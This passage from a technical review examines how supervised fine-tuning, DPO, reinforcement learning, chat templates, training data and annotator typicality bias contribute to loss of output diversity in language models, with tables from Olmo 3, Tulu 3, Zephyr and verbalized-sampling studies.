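Both averaged checkpoints were trained with the same forward-KL loss on the same data. Averaging them restored diversity without changing the divergence, so the loss of diversity in these runs depended heavily on how long training continued. However, the result doesn't show what changed in the later passes, and averaging two models' weights is not the same as averaging their answer probabilities.

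GEM, a method from the 2025 paper *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, changes the loss instead. The motivation, as Yun and colleagues summarize it, is that ordinary likelihood training raises the probability of the observed answer without accounting for other plausible ones, as in the ten-answer example. According to Dang and colleagues, GEM uses a game-theoretic formulation that encourages sparse updates and so preserves more of the model's diversity. The mode-seeking account doesn't easily explain this, because the loss GEM replaces to preserve diversity is a forward KL.

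### Chat templates as a cue

SFT data usually follows a chat template, which places the same special markers around the user's request and before the model's reply in every demonstration. These markers can therefore become a cue for the style and content of the demonstrations, whatever the request.

Yun and colleagues tested this on five instruction-tuned models and nine tasks, giving each model the same requests both in its full template and as plain text. In six tasks, which covered commonsense questions and stories, the models wrote ten answers to each of 512 prompts. The other three tasks asked for news, travel suggestions or books, and the models wrote 1,024 answers for each. Plain requests produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. When asked for random news in plain text, a model wrote about sports, health, politics and other topics, but with the template it wrote overwhelmingly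 about science.

The most relevant model here is Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open checkpoint released after SFT and before preference training. On ROCStories, a set of short everyday stories, the average embedding distance between the model's answers was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it. On the longer WritingPrompts stories, it was 0.52 with the template and 0.62 without it. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model still had some variety that the plain request brought out.

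The exact markers matter less than the dialogue format. Yun and colleagues replaced the special markers with meaningless ones in one condition and with plain speaker labels in another. Both changes increased variety only modestly, and even with the speaker labels it stayed well below the level for a request without a template. Templates also lowered the entropy of the models' token choices early in an answer, when a story's subject or an argument's direction is still open.

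Some of the variety gained by removing the template is probably of little use. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with the template for three epochs on the instruction data from Tulu 3. Removing the template at test time lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39% to 24%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 31% to 16%. A reward model also rated the model's best answers higher with the template than without it.

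A second fine-tuning run avoids this mismatch between training and testing. It used the same instruction data and the usual SFT procedure but had no chat formatting at either stage. A third run kept the template but filled a third of the training data with unformatted text of the kind used in pretraining. Average embedding distances on three tasks were as follows:

| Training and test format | Explanations (ELI5) | WritingPrompts | ROCStories |
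|---|---|---|---|
| Template in both | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Template in training only | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| No template in either | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Template in both, plus unformatted text in training | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The run without a template was more diverse than the fully templated one on eight of the nine tasks. It also scored higher on GSM8K, at 44%, about the same on IFEval, and lower on a coding test. Formatting can therefore change diversity considerably while the loss stays the same. On ROCStories, however, most of the gain from removing the template at test time disappeared when training had no template either, plausibly because the plain request then became the familiar cue. Yun and colleagues did not report the diversity of the untrained Llama model, so these runs show how formatting affects the result of SFT but not how much diversity SFT removed overall.

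### Does most of the loss occur at SFT or at DPO?

Some researchers place most of the loss after SFT. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) reported the steepest fall at DPO, and Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, concludes that DPO, not SFT, drives the collapse. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, restate Liu's conclusion more strongly, saying that SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it.

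Liu's measurements are more mixed. Liu sampled ten short answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and clustered answers whose character pairs overlapped by at least 40%. The answers came from two series of public checkpoints. One goes from Mistral-7B through SFT and DPO to the chat model Zephyr. The other goes from Llama-3.1-8B to Tulu 3, whose final stages combine DPO with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards.

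| Stage | Zephyr: questions with only one cluster | Zephyr: average clusters | Tulu 3: questions with only one cluster | Tulu 3: average clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 9.28 | 0% | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0% | 9.02 |
| After the later stages | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu's conclusion relies on the share of questions with only one cluster. For Zephyr, that was three of 200 questions after SFT and eight after DPO. Zephyr's average number of clusters, which uses all 200 questions, fell by about 0.6 at each stage. Tulu 3's average fell only at SFT and then recovered most of the loss. Liu acknowledges that both stages significantly reduced diversity in the Zephyr series, but Mozo Quesada and colleagues omit this qualification.

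Token entropy better supports Liu's conclusion. The average fell from 1.18 for the base model to 1.06 after SFT and 0.78 after DPO, so the second drop was more than twice the first. But token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token within one answer, not variety among complete answers.

The clustering rule compares spelling, so it can treat paraphrases as different answers. When Liu sampled answers from Qwen3-14B to all 790 TruthfulQA questions, 40% of the questions had a single cluster under this rule, compared with 79% when answers were clustered by embeddings. The result also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 tokens to 200 reduced the share with a single cluster from 32% to 8%. Small differences between training stages could therefore change considerably under another measure or length limit.

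The largest fall in Liu's data was for Qwen3-14B. On the 200 questions, the average number of clusters was 9.26 for the base model and 3.58 for the finished chat model. This fall cannot settle the dispute, because the developers of Qwen3 did not release a separate SFT checkpoint. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from SFT and how much from the later stages.

The template experiments offer some support for attributing the diversity loss to the later training stages. Among the five models that Yun and colleagues tested with templates, Tulu-3-8B-SFT gave the most varied answers on all nine tasks. But the five also differ in base model and training data, so this result is only suggestive.

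Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different amounts and kinds of training. Dang and colleagues found a clear loss of diversity after many passes over a narrow set of mathematics problems. Zephyr's DPO stage made one pass over about 60,000 preference pairs, and Tulu 3 used a more varied preference dataset. With only a few training recipes and several incompatible measures, there is little basis for saying that either SFT or DPO generally causes most of the loss. The Olmo 3 checkpoints offer a better way to separate the effects of training stage and data.

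### What the SFT results rule out

The SFT results contradict the prediction that collapse requires reverse KL. The strongest evidence is Dang and colleagues' experiment, where three measures of diversity fell during training with a forward-KL loss and some correct answers became harder to sample. Liu's Zephyr results add a direct comparison with a base model, but the average cluster count fell by only about 7% at SFT, which is too small to count as a collapse.

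This is consistent with the mathematics of KL. In the ten-answer example, the target contains one answer, and the trained model covers it. It is a mistake to expect a mode-covering loss to preserve variety in the base model that the training data lacks.

The SFT results also leave open whether reverse KL's mode-seeking behavior removes more diversity later, during reinforcement learning. Testing this requires comparing the SFT model with the model after reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model is not enough, because the difference includes any diversity that SFT removed.

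The KL penalty in standard RLHF cannot restore the base model's diversity after SFT, because the reference policy is the SFT model. Raising beta keeps the policy closer to that narrowed model.

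## Does training data matter more than the objective?

If the same SFT loss collapses one model and hardly affects another, the data may explain the difference. Few experiments can check this, because developers often release only a finished model and tend to change the data and the training method together. Olmo 3 allows such a check because its developers put two versions through the same stages (SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) with different data. Karouzos and colleagues used the checkpoints from each stage to find out where diversity disappears. If the objective alone determines how much diversity a stage removes, both versions should lose similar amounts at the same stages.

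### Two data recipes, one sequence of stages

The study covers 13 checkpoints: the base model, three from the Think version, three from the Instruct version, and six RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct answers directly, and its SFT data has about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several generations of GPT models.

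Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and code to stories and contested questions. They removed any reasoning traces before measuring variety. The average embedding distance between answers changed as follows, in percentage points of the base model's value:

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
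| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, partly because Think had less left before DPO. The gap remains in relative terms, as DPO removed about 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity and about 11% of Think's. Whether a stage uses DPO is therefore a poor predictor of how much diversity it will remove.

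The averages also hide large differences between tasks. DPO lowered Instruct by 63 points on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about what programs do, but raised it by 21 points on GSM8K.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep drop in diversity at SFT to its two teachers, which came from related lines of development and wrote similar answers. After SFT, Think was less diverse than Instruct on 13 of the 15 tasks, all but IFEval and WildBench (a set of real user requests).

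Think and Instruct also differ in answer format, so the reasoning itself might narrow the answers that follow it. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each Think reply with an empty reasoning block, which made the models skip their reasoning. On most tasks the answers stayed about as similar to each other as before, and the researchers concluded that the collapse is in the weights. Summarization is an exception that they overlook in the text. On summaries of Reddit posts, the finished Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it also rose on both sets of news articles. Some of this variety was probably worthless, because a judge model preferred the Reddit summaries to the reference summaries only 13% of the time, down from 38%.

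### Errors removed and correct answers lost

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. For six tasks with automatic checks, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. The correct answers have become more alike if both distances fall by the same amount, but if only the first falls, the model has mainly dropped its errors.

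The table below compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The fourth column gives the fall among correct answers as a share of the fall among all answers, calculated from the study's per-task results. The last column gives the share reported in the study's text.

| Task | Fall among all answers | Fall among correct answers | Share lost among correct answers | Share stated in the text |
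|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 0.195 | 0.178 | 91% | 83% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.089 | 0.062 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.094 | 0.061 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.222 | 0.138 | 62% | 38% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.097 | 0.058 | 60% | 57–64% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.318 | 0.032 | 10% | under 10% |

The two sets of figures mostly agree on the ranking, but they differ widely on MBPP. The stated 38% and the recalculated 62% add up to 100%, so the text may have swapped the two shares. With the recalculated value, narrowing among correct answers accounts for more than half of the loss on five of the six tasks.

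The HumanEval result is weak evidence that almost all of the loss there is harmless. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems in 16 attempts, and measuring the distance between correct answers requires at least two per problem. The base model's figure therefore comes from at most 23 problems, probably easy ones, while Instruct's covers nearly the whole test.

Variety among correct answers also has practical value. On the MATH algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed both answered about 49% correctly, but the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as far apart as the Think model's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

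### Confounds in the Olmo comparison

The Instruct version's SFT started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, so Instruct's "−38" is the net result of two rounds of SFT. The first round reduced semantic diversity to 38% of the base level. The second, which was ordinary SFT with the same likelihood loss, raised it by 24 points to 62%.

This is further evidence that the SFT loss has no fixed effect on diversity, but it makes the two datasets harder to compare, because nobody knows how Instruct's data would have affected a fresh base model. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery may come from retraining a collapsed model, regardless of what the new data contains.

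The datasets also differ in much more than the number of teachers. Instruct's data has different source models, no reasoning traces, and examples of calling software functions. Its DPO data adds multi-turn conversations and preference pairs judged by a GPT model. The study compares two recipes without random assignment, so any of these differences could explain the result. It usually reports that the location of collapse "co-varies" with the data, but its abstract makes the stronger claim that data composition determines the collapse.

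The reinforcement learning stages can't show how a KL penalty affects diversity either, because none of them used one. Karouzos and colleagues list removing the penalty, "as in RL-Zero", among the changes that could preserve diversity. But Think and Instruct also had no penalty in their final stage, so its absence can't explain why RL-Zero kept so much more diversity. RL-Zero differs from them in skipping SFT and DPO.

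RL-Zero also learned much less. Its variants solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, about the same as the base model and far below Think. A judge model rated their stories about the same as the base model's. A model that has changed little will keep most of its diversity. One variant, which trained for longer on code, did improve on HumanEval, from the base model's 2% to 67%. Its correct programs had an embedding distance of 0.07, lower than the finished Instruct model's 0.09, although the two were almost level on a measure of program structure.

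One result counts against the narrower mode-seeking account, which attributes collapse to the penalty toward the reference policy. On GSM8K, Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed 37 points of diversity without any such penalty. Accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, while the distance among correct solutions fell from 0.137 to 0.074. Removing errors can't explain that fall. The result is still consistent with the broader account, in which all reward maximization counts as reverse KL.

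### Is there a floor that data cannot move?

Think and Instruct lost diversity at different stages but ended with similar amounts. On PRISM, a set of questions about values and contested topics, both retained 22%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that data determines when and how sharply diversity falls but not the level it reaches. They add that algorithmic changes, such as forward KL or entropy constraints, "appear necessary to shift the floor". If they are right, the amount of diversity that remains depends more on the objective than on the data.

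The evidence for a floor is thin, though, because it comes from two finished models that share an SFT checkpoint, which may explain their resemblance. The match is also looser on individual tasks. On Reddit summaries, Instruct retained 59% and Think 46%, while on WildBench, Instruct retained 35% and Think 52%. No model in the study was trained with forward KL or an entropy constraint, so there is no direct evidence from it that these changes would help.

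### More data from a varied target

A better test of the role of data starts with data whose variety is known and checks whether a model learns that variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) did this with human survey answers and computer programs in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

The measure here is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people choose equally among five options, it is 0.2. If a model picks one option 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, it is 0.65. Dividing the model's value by the human one gives a collision ratio of 3.25. The model's answers have too little variety when the ratio is above 1 and too much when it is below 1.

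Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most

√KL(p ‖ q),

where p is the target distribution over answers and q is the model's. A forward KL of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of at most 0.1. The proof goes through total variation distance, which is the same in both directions, so the same bound holds for reverse KL. A model that gets close to its target in either direction must have nearly the target's diversity. The direction can matter only while the model is still some distance away.

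With limited data, SFT can err either way. For a given context, let b be the model's average probability for each token over many training runs, minus the target's. The expected collision ratio is then

1 + [variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b] / Σ p²,

where the variance is between runs. The variance and the squared bias can only push the ratio up, toward collapse. The last term can have either sign, and it is negative when the model underrates the tokens that are common in the target. Skobelev and colleagues checked this by training thousands of small transformers on artificial languages. Models that started from random weights were too varied after the smallest amounts of data, and most of those with more data were too narrow.

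The survey experiment used four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked one question from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies or the World Values Survey. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on more than roughly 3,000 examples of human answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

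Small datasets sometimes worsened the results. Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to the human level, reached a ratio of 2.2 on the General Social Survey early in training, then recovered.

On CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the two Gemma models started with less structural variety than the human solutions, and the two Qwen models started with more. SFT moved all four toward the human level.

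These experiments show that a forward-KL loss can restore variety when the data contains it, which fits the rise in diversity during Instruct's second round of SFT. But the surveys are an easy case because they have few answer options and the data contains many different answers to the same question, whereas a typical instruction dataset often has one answer per prompt. Skobelev and colleagues trained only with SFT, so their results can't show whether data matters more than the objective.

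How a model trains on the same data may matter. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that standard SFT reduced the semantic diversity of stories, and reduced it more in larger models. At 2.5 billion parameters, a method that uses annotations to anchor the meaning of answers closed about 85% of the diversity gap with the base model. Its GSM8K accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 35.4% for standard SFT.

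### From 4% of the stories to 88%

If models copied the frequencies in their training data, a story they often produce would be common in that data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) looked for the source of one such story. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five plain requests such as "Write a story." At least one of just eleven words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%.

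The Allen Institute's model was a version of Olmo, whose training data is public. In Olmo 3's post-training data, Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories, and only 3,053 of them, or 3.8%, contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% among the preferred answers in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Frequencies per million words show how far the generated stories depart from every possible source:

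| Word | Published novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction | Generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite this work as tracing the pattern all the way back to its source documents, but Hamilton and Mimno are more cautious. They matched words and did not retrain a model without the 3,053 stories, so they can't say whether removing those stories would change anything. They also conclude that how often the words appear in the data doesn't explain their dominance. They suggest that alignment might steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, but leave this for future work.

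The result therefore gives each side only partial support. The names are far more common in post-training fiction than in novels, so they may have come from the data, but something then made them much more common still. A preference for such stories could do this. According to the formula for the KL-regularized optimum, a reward advantage of about 0.5 would raise a group of answers from 3.8% to 88% at β = 0.1.

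The 3.8% may also be the wrong baseline. Many stories in the data probably answer detailed requests, such as a request for fan fiction about a particular cartoon, and a model could learn to write those only when asked. A better baseline would be the share of lighthouse stories among answers to requests that just ask for a story, which Hamilton and Mimno do not report.

### Several objectives under a change of domain

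The Olmo team's checkpoints fix the objectives in advance. In the earlier *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained their own models and varied both the training data and the objective. Starting from the Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B base models, they compared SFT with five preference methods, including DPO, GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, the older standard method for RLHF). They tested how well a model with preference training in one domain, such as summaries of Reddit posts, did in another, such as news.

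The data conditions ranged from training only on data from the original domain to pseudo-labeling, in which a larger teacher model writes answers for the new domain. With pseudo-labeling, training treats each teacher answer as better than the original answer in the dataset.

For Llama, this change of data affected news summaries more than the choice of objective did. With Reddit data at both the SFT and preference stages, a judge preferred the model's summary to the human reference between 35% and 59% of the time across four preference methods. With pseudo-labels, the range was 79% to 83%. SFT on the pseudo-labels without a preference stage also reached 83%.

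From results like these, Karouzos and colleagues conclude in their domain-shift study that the adaptation strategy "often matters more than the alignment objective". But the percentages measure quality, and the factor that most affects quality can have less effect on diversity. They measured diversity only for summaries, and report that pseudo-labeling caused mode collapse there. That fits the pattern in Olmo's Think version, since in both cases the model learned from answers by very few teachers.

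### A decisive experiment

To compare the effects of data and objectives, researchers would have to train every combination of several datasets and several objectives from the same checkpoint. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) made part of this comparison in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, testing standard SFT and several alternative losses on instruction and mathematics data with models from several families. They report that standard SFT narrowed the models' output and that their own loss, TOFU, preserved more variety at similar quality. TOFU gives extra weight to tokens to which the model assigns too little probability and keeps the model's predictions from becoming too certain.

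Klypa and Cherednichenko also prove that the gradient of GEM, the diversity-preserving SFT loss, equals that of ordinary cross-entropy on a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. The sharpened copy fits the data while the model itself stays flatter, so GEM can preserve diversity without reversing the direction of KL. All of the objectives in the experiment are forms of SFT, so it doesn't test rewards or KL penalties.

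A full version could start with one base model, one set of prompts and a large pool of answers from ten teachers. Three datasets of equal size would contain answers from one teacher, two teachers and all ten. The objectives would include SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty, a forward-KL penalty and no penalty. These objectives need different inputs, so the same scoring rule would have to supply them all. SFT would train on the highest-scoring answers, DPO would pair high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, and reinforcement learning would use a reward model trained on the same dataset's scores.

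Researchers would also have to compare checkpoints at equal accuracy or reward, and measure variety among correct answers separately. RL-Zero's 93% and Think's 38% aren't directly comparable, because Think solves far more problems. Each combination needs several runs with different random seeds, because otherwise a small difference between objectives could be chance.

Even then, there may be no general answer to which factor matters more. If DPO removes little diversity after narrow SFT and a lot after broad SFT, as the Olmo figures suggest, its effect depends on the SFT data. The ranking would also depend on how much the experiment varies each factor. For example, going from one teacher to ten is a much larger change than going from β = 0.1 to β = 0.09.

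## Do annotators' preferences for typical text cause collapse?

When two good answers earn equal rewards, the KL-regularized optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio between them. Rewards learned from human comparisons are rarely equal, and if annotators tend to choose familiar wording, the reward will favor answers that were already common. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) calls this tendency typicality bias and describes it as a fundamental and pervasive cause of collapse. The idea draws on findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed text as more truthful.

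### How the optimum amplifies a small bias

Zhang and colleagues split the learned reward for an answer into its true quality and a bonus for typicality:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π₀(y) + ε.

Alpha (α) is the weight of the bias, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-regularized optimum gives

G(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β).

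With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6. If two answers are equally good and one is twice as likely as the other under the reference policy, it is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely under the optimal policy. At β = 0.01, the power is 51, and the less likely answer has almost no probability. Among equally good answers, a power of 6 has the same effect as sampling whole answers from the reference policy at a temperature of 1/6.

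At the same β, a forward-KL penalty would weaken this effect but not remove it. In the two-answer example, the more typical answer is about 12 times as likely as the other at the forward-KL optimum for β = 0.1.

Collecting more preference data would not help either. Skobelev and colleagues point out that a perfectly estimated reward still contains whatever bias the annotators share.

### Estimating alpha

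Zhang and colleagues estimated alpha from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and had equal correctness ratings. For each pair, they calculated the difference in average log-probability per token under a large base model, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The coefficient on this log-probability difference is the estimate of alpha. They also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, controlling for the difference in correctness.

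| Base model | Pairs | Alpha | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| GLM 4.5 | All | 0.49 | 0.05 |

Among the matched pairs, being one standard deviation more typical raised a text's odds of receiving the higher helpfulness rating by 42 to 47%. These estimates are very unlikely to be this far from zero by chance.

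A broader check tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The models assigned a higher likelihood to the preferred answer than to the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This check did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 annotated one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

The estimates cannot be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured alpha per unit of *average* log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an alpha of 0.57 per unit of average log-probability is 0.0057 per unit of total log-probability. At β = 0.1, the power is then about 1.06, which raises a 2:1 ratio to only 2.1:1. The 64:1 example therefore illustrates the formula but gives little evidence of how strongly the bias affects stories.

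The bias could still have a large effect on long answers, because their probabilities usually differ by far more than 2:1. The reported odds ratios imply that one standard deviation among the matched pairs was about 0.6 per token. If the reward model keeps the regression's scale, a gap of that size multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by more than 30 at β = 0.1.

Another mismatch concerns the reference policy. In standard RLHF this is the SFT model, but Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with pretrained base models. If the two differ, the optimum is proportional to

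π₀(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β),

so the bias favors what the base model finds probable. That is hard to square with the names in collapsed stories. The name "Elara" is far more common in generated stories than in the pretraining fiction that Hamilton and Mimno examined. One of Zhang and colleagues' own examples of collapse is a set of three stories that all open with Elara vanishing. A preference for text that the base model finds probable should favor more common names, unless the rest of such a story is so predictable that it makes up for the name.

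### What else could produce the correlation?

Equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear, complete and relevant answer is likely to be both more helpful and more probable under a base model. Some of the measured alpha may therefore belong in the true-quality term.

Length is another possible confounder. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) explain in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that the opening tokens of a text are the hardest to predict, so short texts look less typical on a per-token average. They scored a one-word story, "Silence", without its prompt and got an average surprise (negative log-probability per token) of 6.2, compared with about 2 for typical base-model stories scored after their prompts. Scoring an answer after its prompt, as Zhang and colleagues' formula does, reduces the problem. But Zhang and colleagues' regression has no term for length, and annotators may prefer longer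 answers for reasons other than typicality. *BA-DPO* (2026) treats length and formatting as annotator biases in their own right and studies both in preferences from real annotators.

Time pressure could also contribute. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that hurried annotators may rely on superficial features instead of evaluating carefully. Familiar wording could be one such feature, but so could a confident tone or a neat list.

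Any reward that rises with log-probability sharpens the distribution, so the optimum is the same whether the correlation comes from bias or from real quality. The source does matter for the remedy, because subtracting the correlated term from the reward would make answers worse if that term measures clarity, but not if it is pure bias.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this indirectly with stories. If preference training teaches a model to prefer typical text, the model should favor predictable stories more strongly when judging them after DPO than before. They had each public checkpoint from two 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, compare 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Their analysis held story length fixed.

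For OLMo-2, each extra unit of surprise per token lowered a story's chance of being judged better by 5.7 percentage points at the base stage and 6.4 after DPO. For Zephyr, it raised that chance by 2.4 points at the base stage and 7.6 after DPO. These estimates are quite uncertain because there were only ten writing prompts, but the 95% upper bound on any increase in the preference for predictable stories was 2.7 points for an average pair. This is weak evidence against a strong typicality bias in the preference data for stories. The evidence is indirect because the judgments came from models rather than annotators, and a model's judgments may not match what DPO taught it to write.

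### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that requires no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues compare 30 jokes from six such requests with 30 jokes requested one at a time.

The argument assumes a model so collapsed that it gives only its most probable output to any prompt. When asked for a joke, it gives one stereotypical joke. When asked for a list of jokes, it gives its most probable list, which contains several. If the list also includes probabilities, they can in principle reproduce the pretrained distribution over jokes. The proof shows only that such an output could exist, because it sets the stated probabilities equal to the pretrained ones. Whether a real model gives accurate probabilities has to be tested. In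 one favorable case, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in an open pretraining corpus.

For creative writing, Zhang and colleagues tested nine or ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 prompts per task. They measured diversity as embedding distance times 100 and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score quality out of 100. Averaging their results over the models gives:

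| Task | Diversity: direct | Diversity: plain list | Diversity: verbalized | Quality: direct | Quality: plain list | Quality: verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 82.8 |

Verbalized sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and slightly lowered quality, most of all for stories. Most of the gain came from asking for several answers at once. Asking for a list without probabilities produced 66% of the improvement for poems, 59% for stories and 85% for jokes. A variant in which the model reasons before listing its answers did better on poems, scoring 25.8 for diversity and 64.7 for quality.

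Human raters saw a larger gain in diversity from adding probabilities to the list request for stories and poems than for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 for direct requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. For poems, the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. Jokes scored 2.93 for plain lists and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Each task used outputs from only one model.

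The added variety also made the text more useful as training data. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method and fine-tuned small models on the results. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 30.6% for models trained on directly requested questions, 34.3% for plain lists and 36.1% for verbalized sampling.

An independent comparison was less favorable to verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested it against a simple request to generate all possible answers, using questions with many valid answers. After 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request reached 92.8% coverage. Also asking for probabilities lowered coverage to 87.2%, and the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 77.6%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, coverage was 92.4% for the simple request, 93.8% with probabilities added,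 and 89.3% for the original prompt. Adding probabilities to a well-phrased request for a list therefore doesn't reliably improve coverage.

### Why recovery does not identify the cause

Verbalized sampling changes only the prompt, not the weights, so the model could already produce any good answers that the method adds. Collapse in these models is therefore at least partly a narrowing of what they produce for ordinary requests. Some of the added variety may come from the list format, though, because a model writing a list has its earlier items in context and can avoid repeating them.

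Annotator bias is only one possible reason for this kind of narrowing. SFT on one demonstration per prompt could teach a model to give a standard answer to a standard request while leaving its answers to list requests varied. Yun and colleagues found that removing the chat template also made answers more varied, even in a model that had not yet undergone preference training. Other prompt changes do little. For example, making Olmo's Think model skip its written reasoning left diversity about the same on most tasks.

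To test whether typicality bias causes collapse, researchers would have to change the preference data. They could train two reward models on datasets of equal size and quality, one with ordinary comparison pairs and one with pairs balanced so that annotators chose the more typical answer half the time. If policies trained from the same SFT checkpoint with these reward models then differed in diversity, typicality bias would be the likely reason. Zhang and colleagues compared prompts and training stages but did not vary the preference data in this way.

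### Default answers and steerability

Prompting can recover variety only if the model still responds to the prompt. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish a model's default (how it answers when nobody specifies a perspective) from its steerability (its ability to adopt a requested one). They trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favors individual autonomy and one that favors the group. Each training run rewarded answers on only one side of one of six cultural dimensions.

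The experiment used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. Under all three methods, the trained side came to dominate the default answers, even on topics absent from training. With SFT, models chose it on nearly all test questions after training on a small fraction of the data.

Steerability declined too. The models could at first argue for either side on request, but with more training they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty made this worse. When models answered in their own words, the decline came later, so some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it.

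In most of these failures, the model also could not recognize which answer matched the requested side. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the final Llama models on recognition questions alone. After a few updates, recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default changed little. The prompts for the two tasks had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between near-identical tasks.

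These results limit what we can conclude from verbalized sampling. A model with narrow default outputs may still produce varied ones under a different prompt, as Zhang and colleagues found, but strong one-sided training can leave it unable to do so even when explicitly instructed. The models recovered quickly, though, which suggests that their weights had kept much of what they needed. Deployed models train on many objectives at once, so they may lose less steerability.

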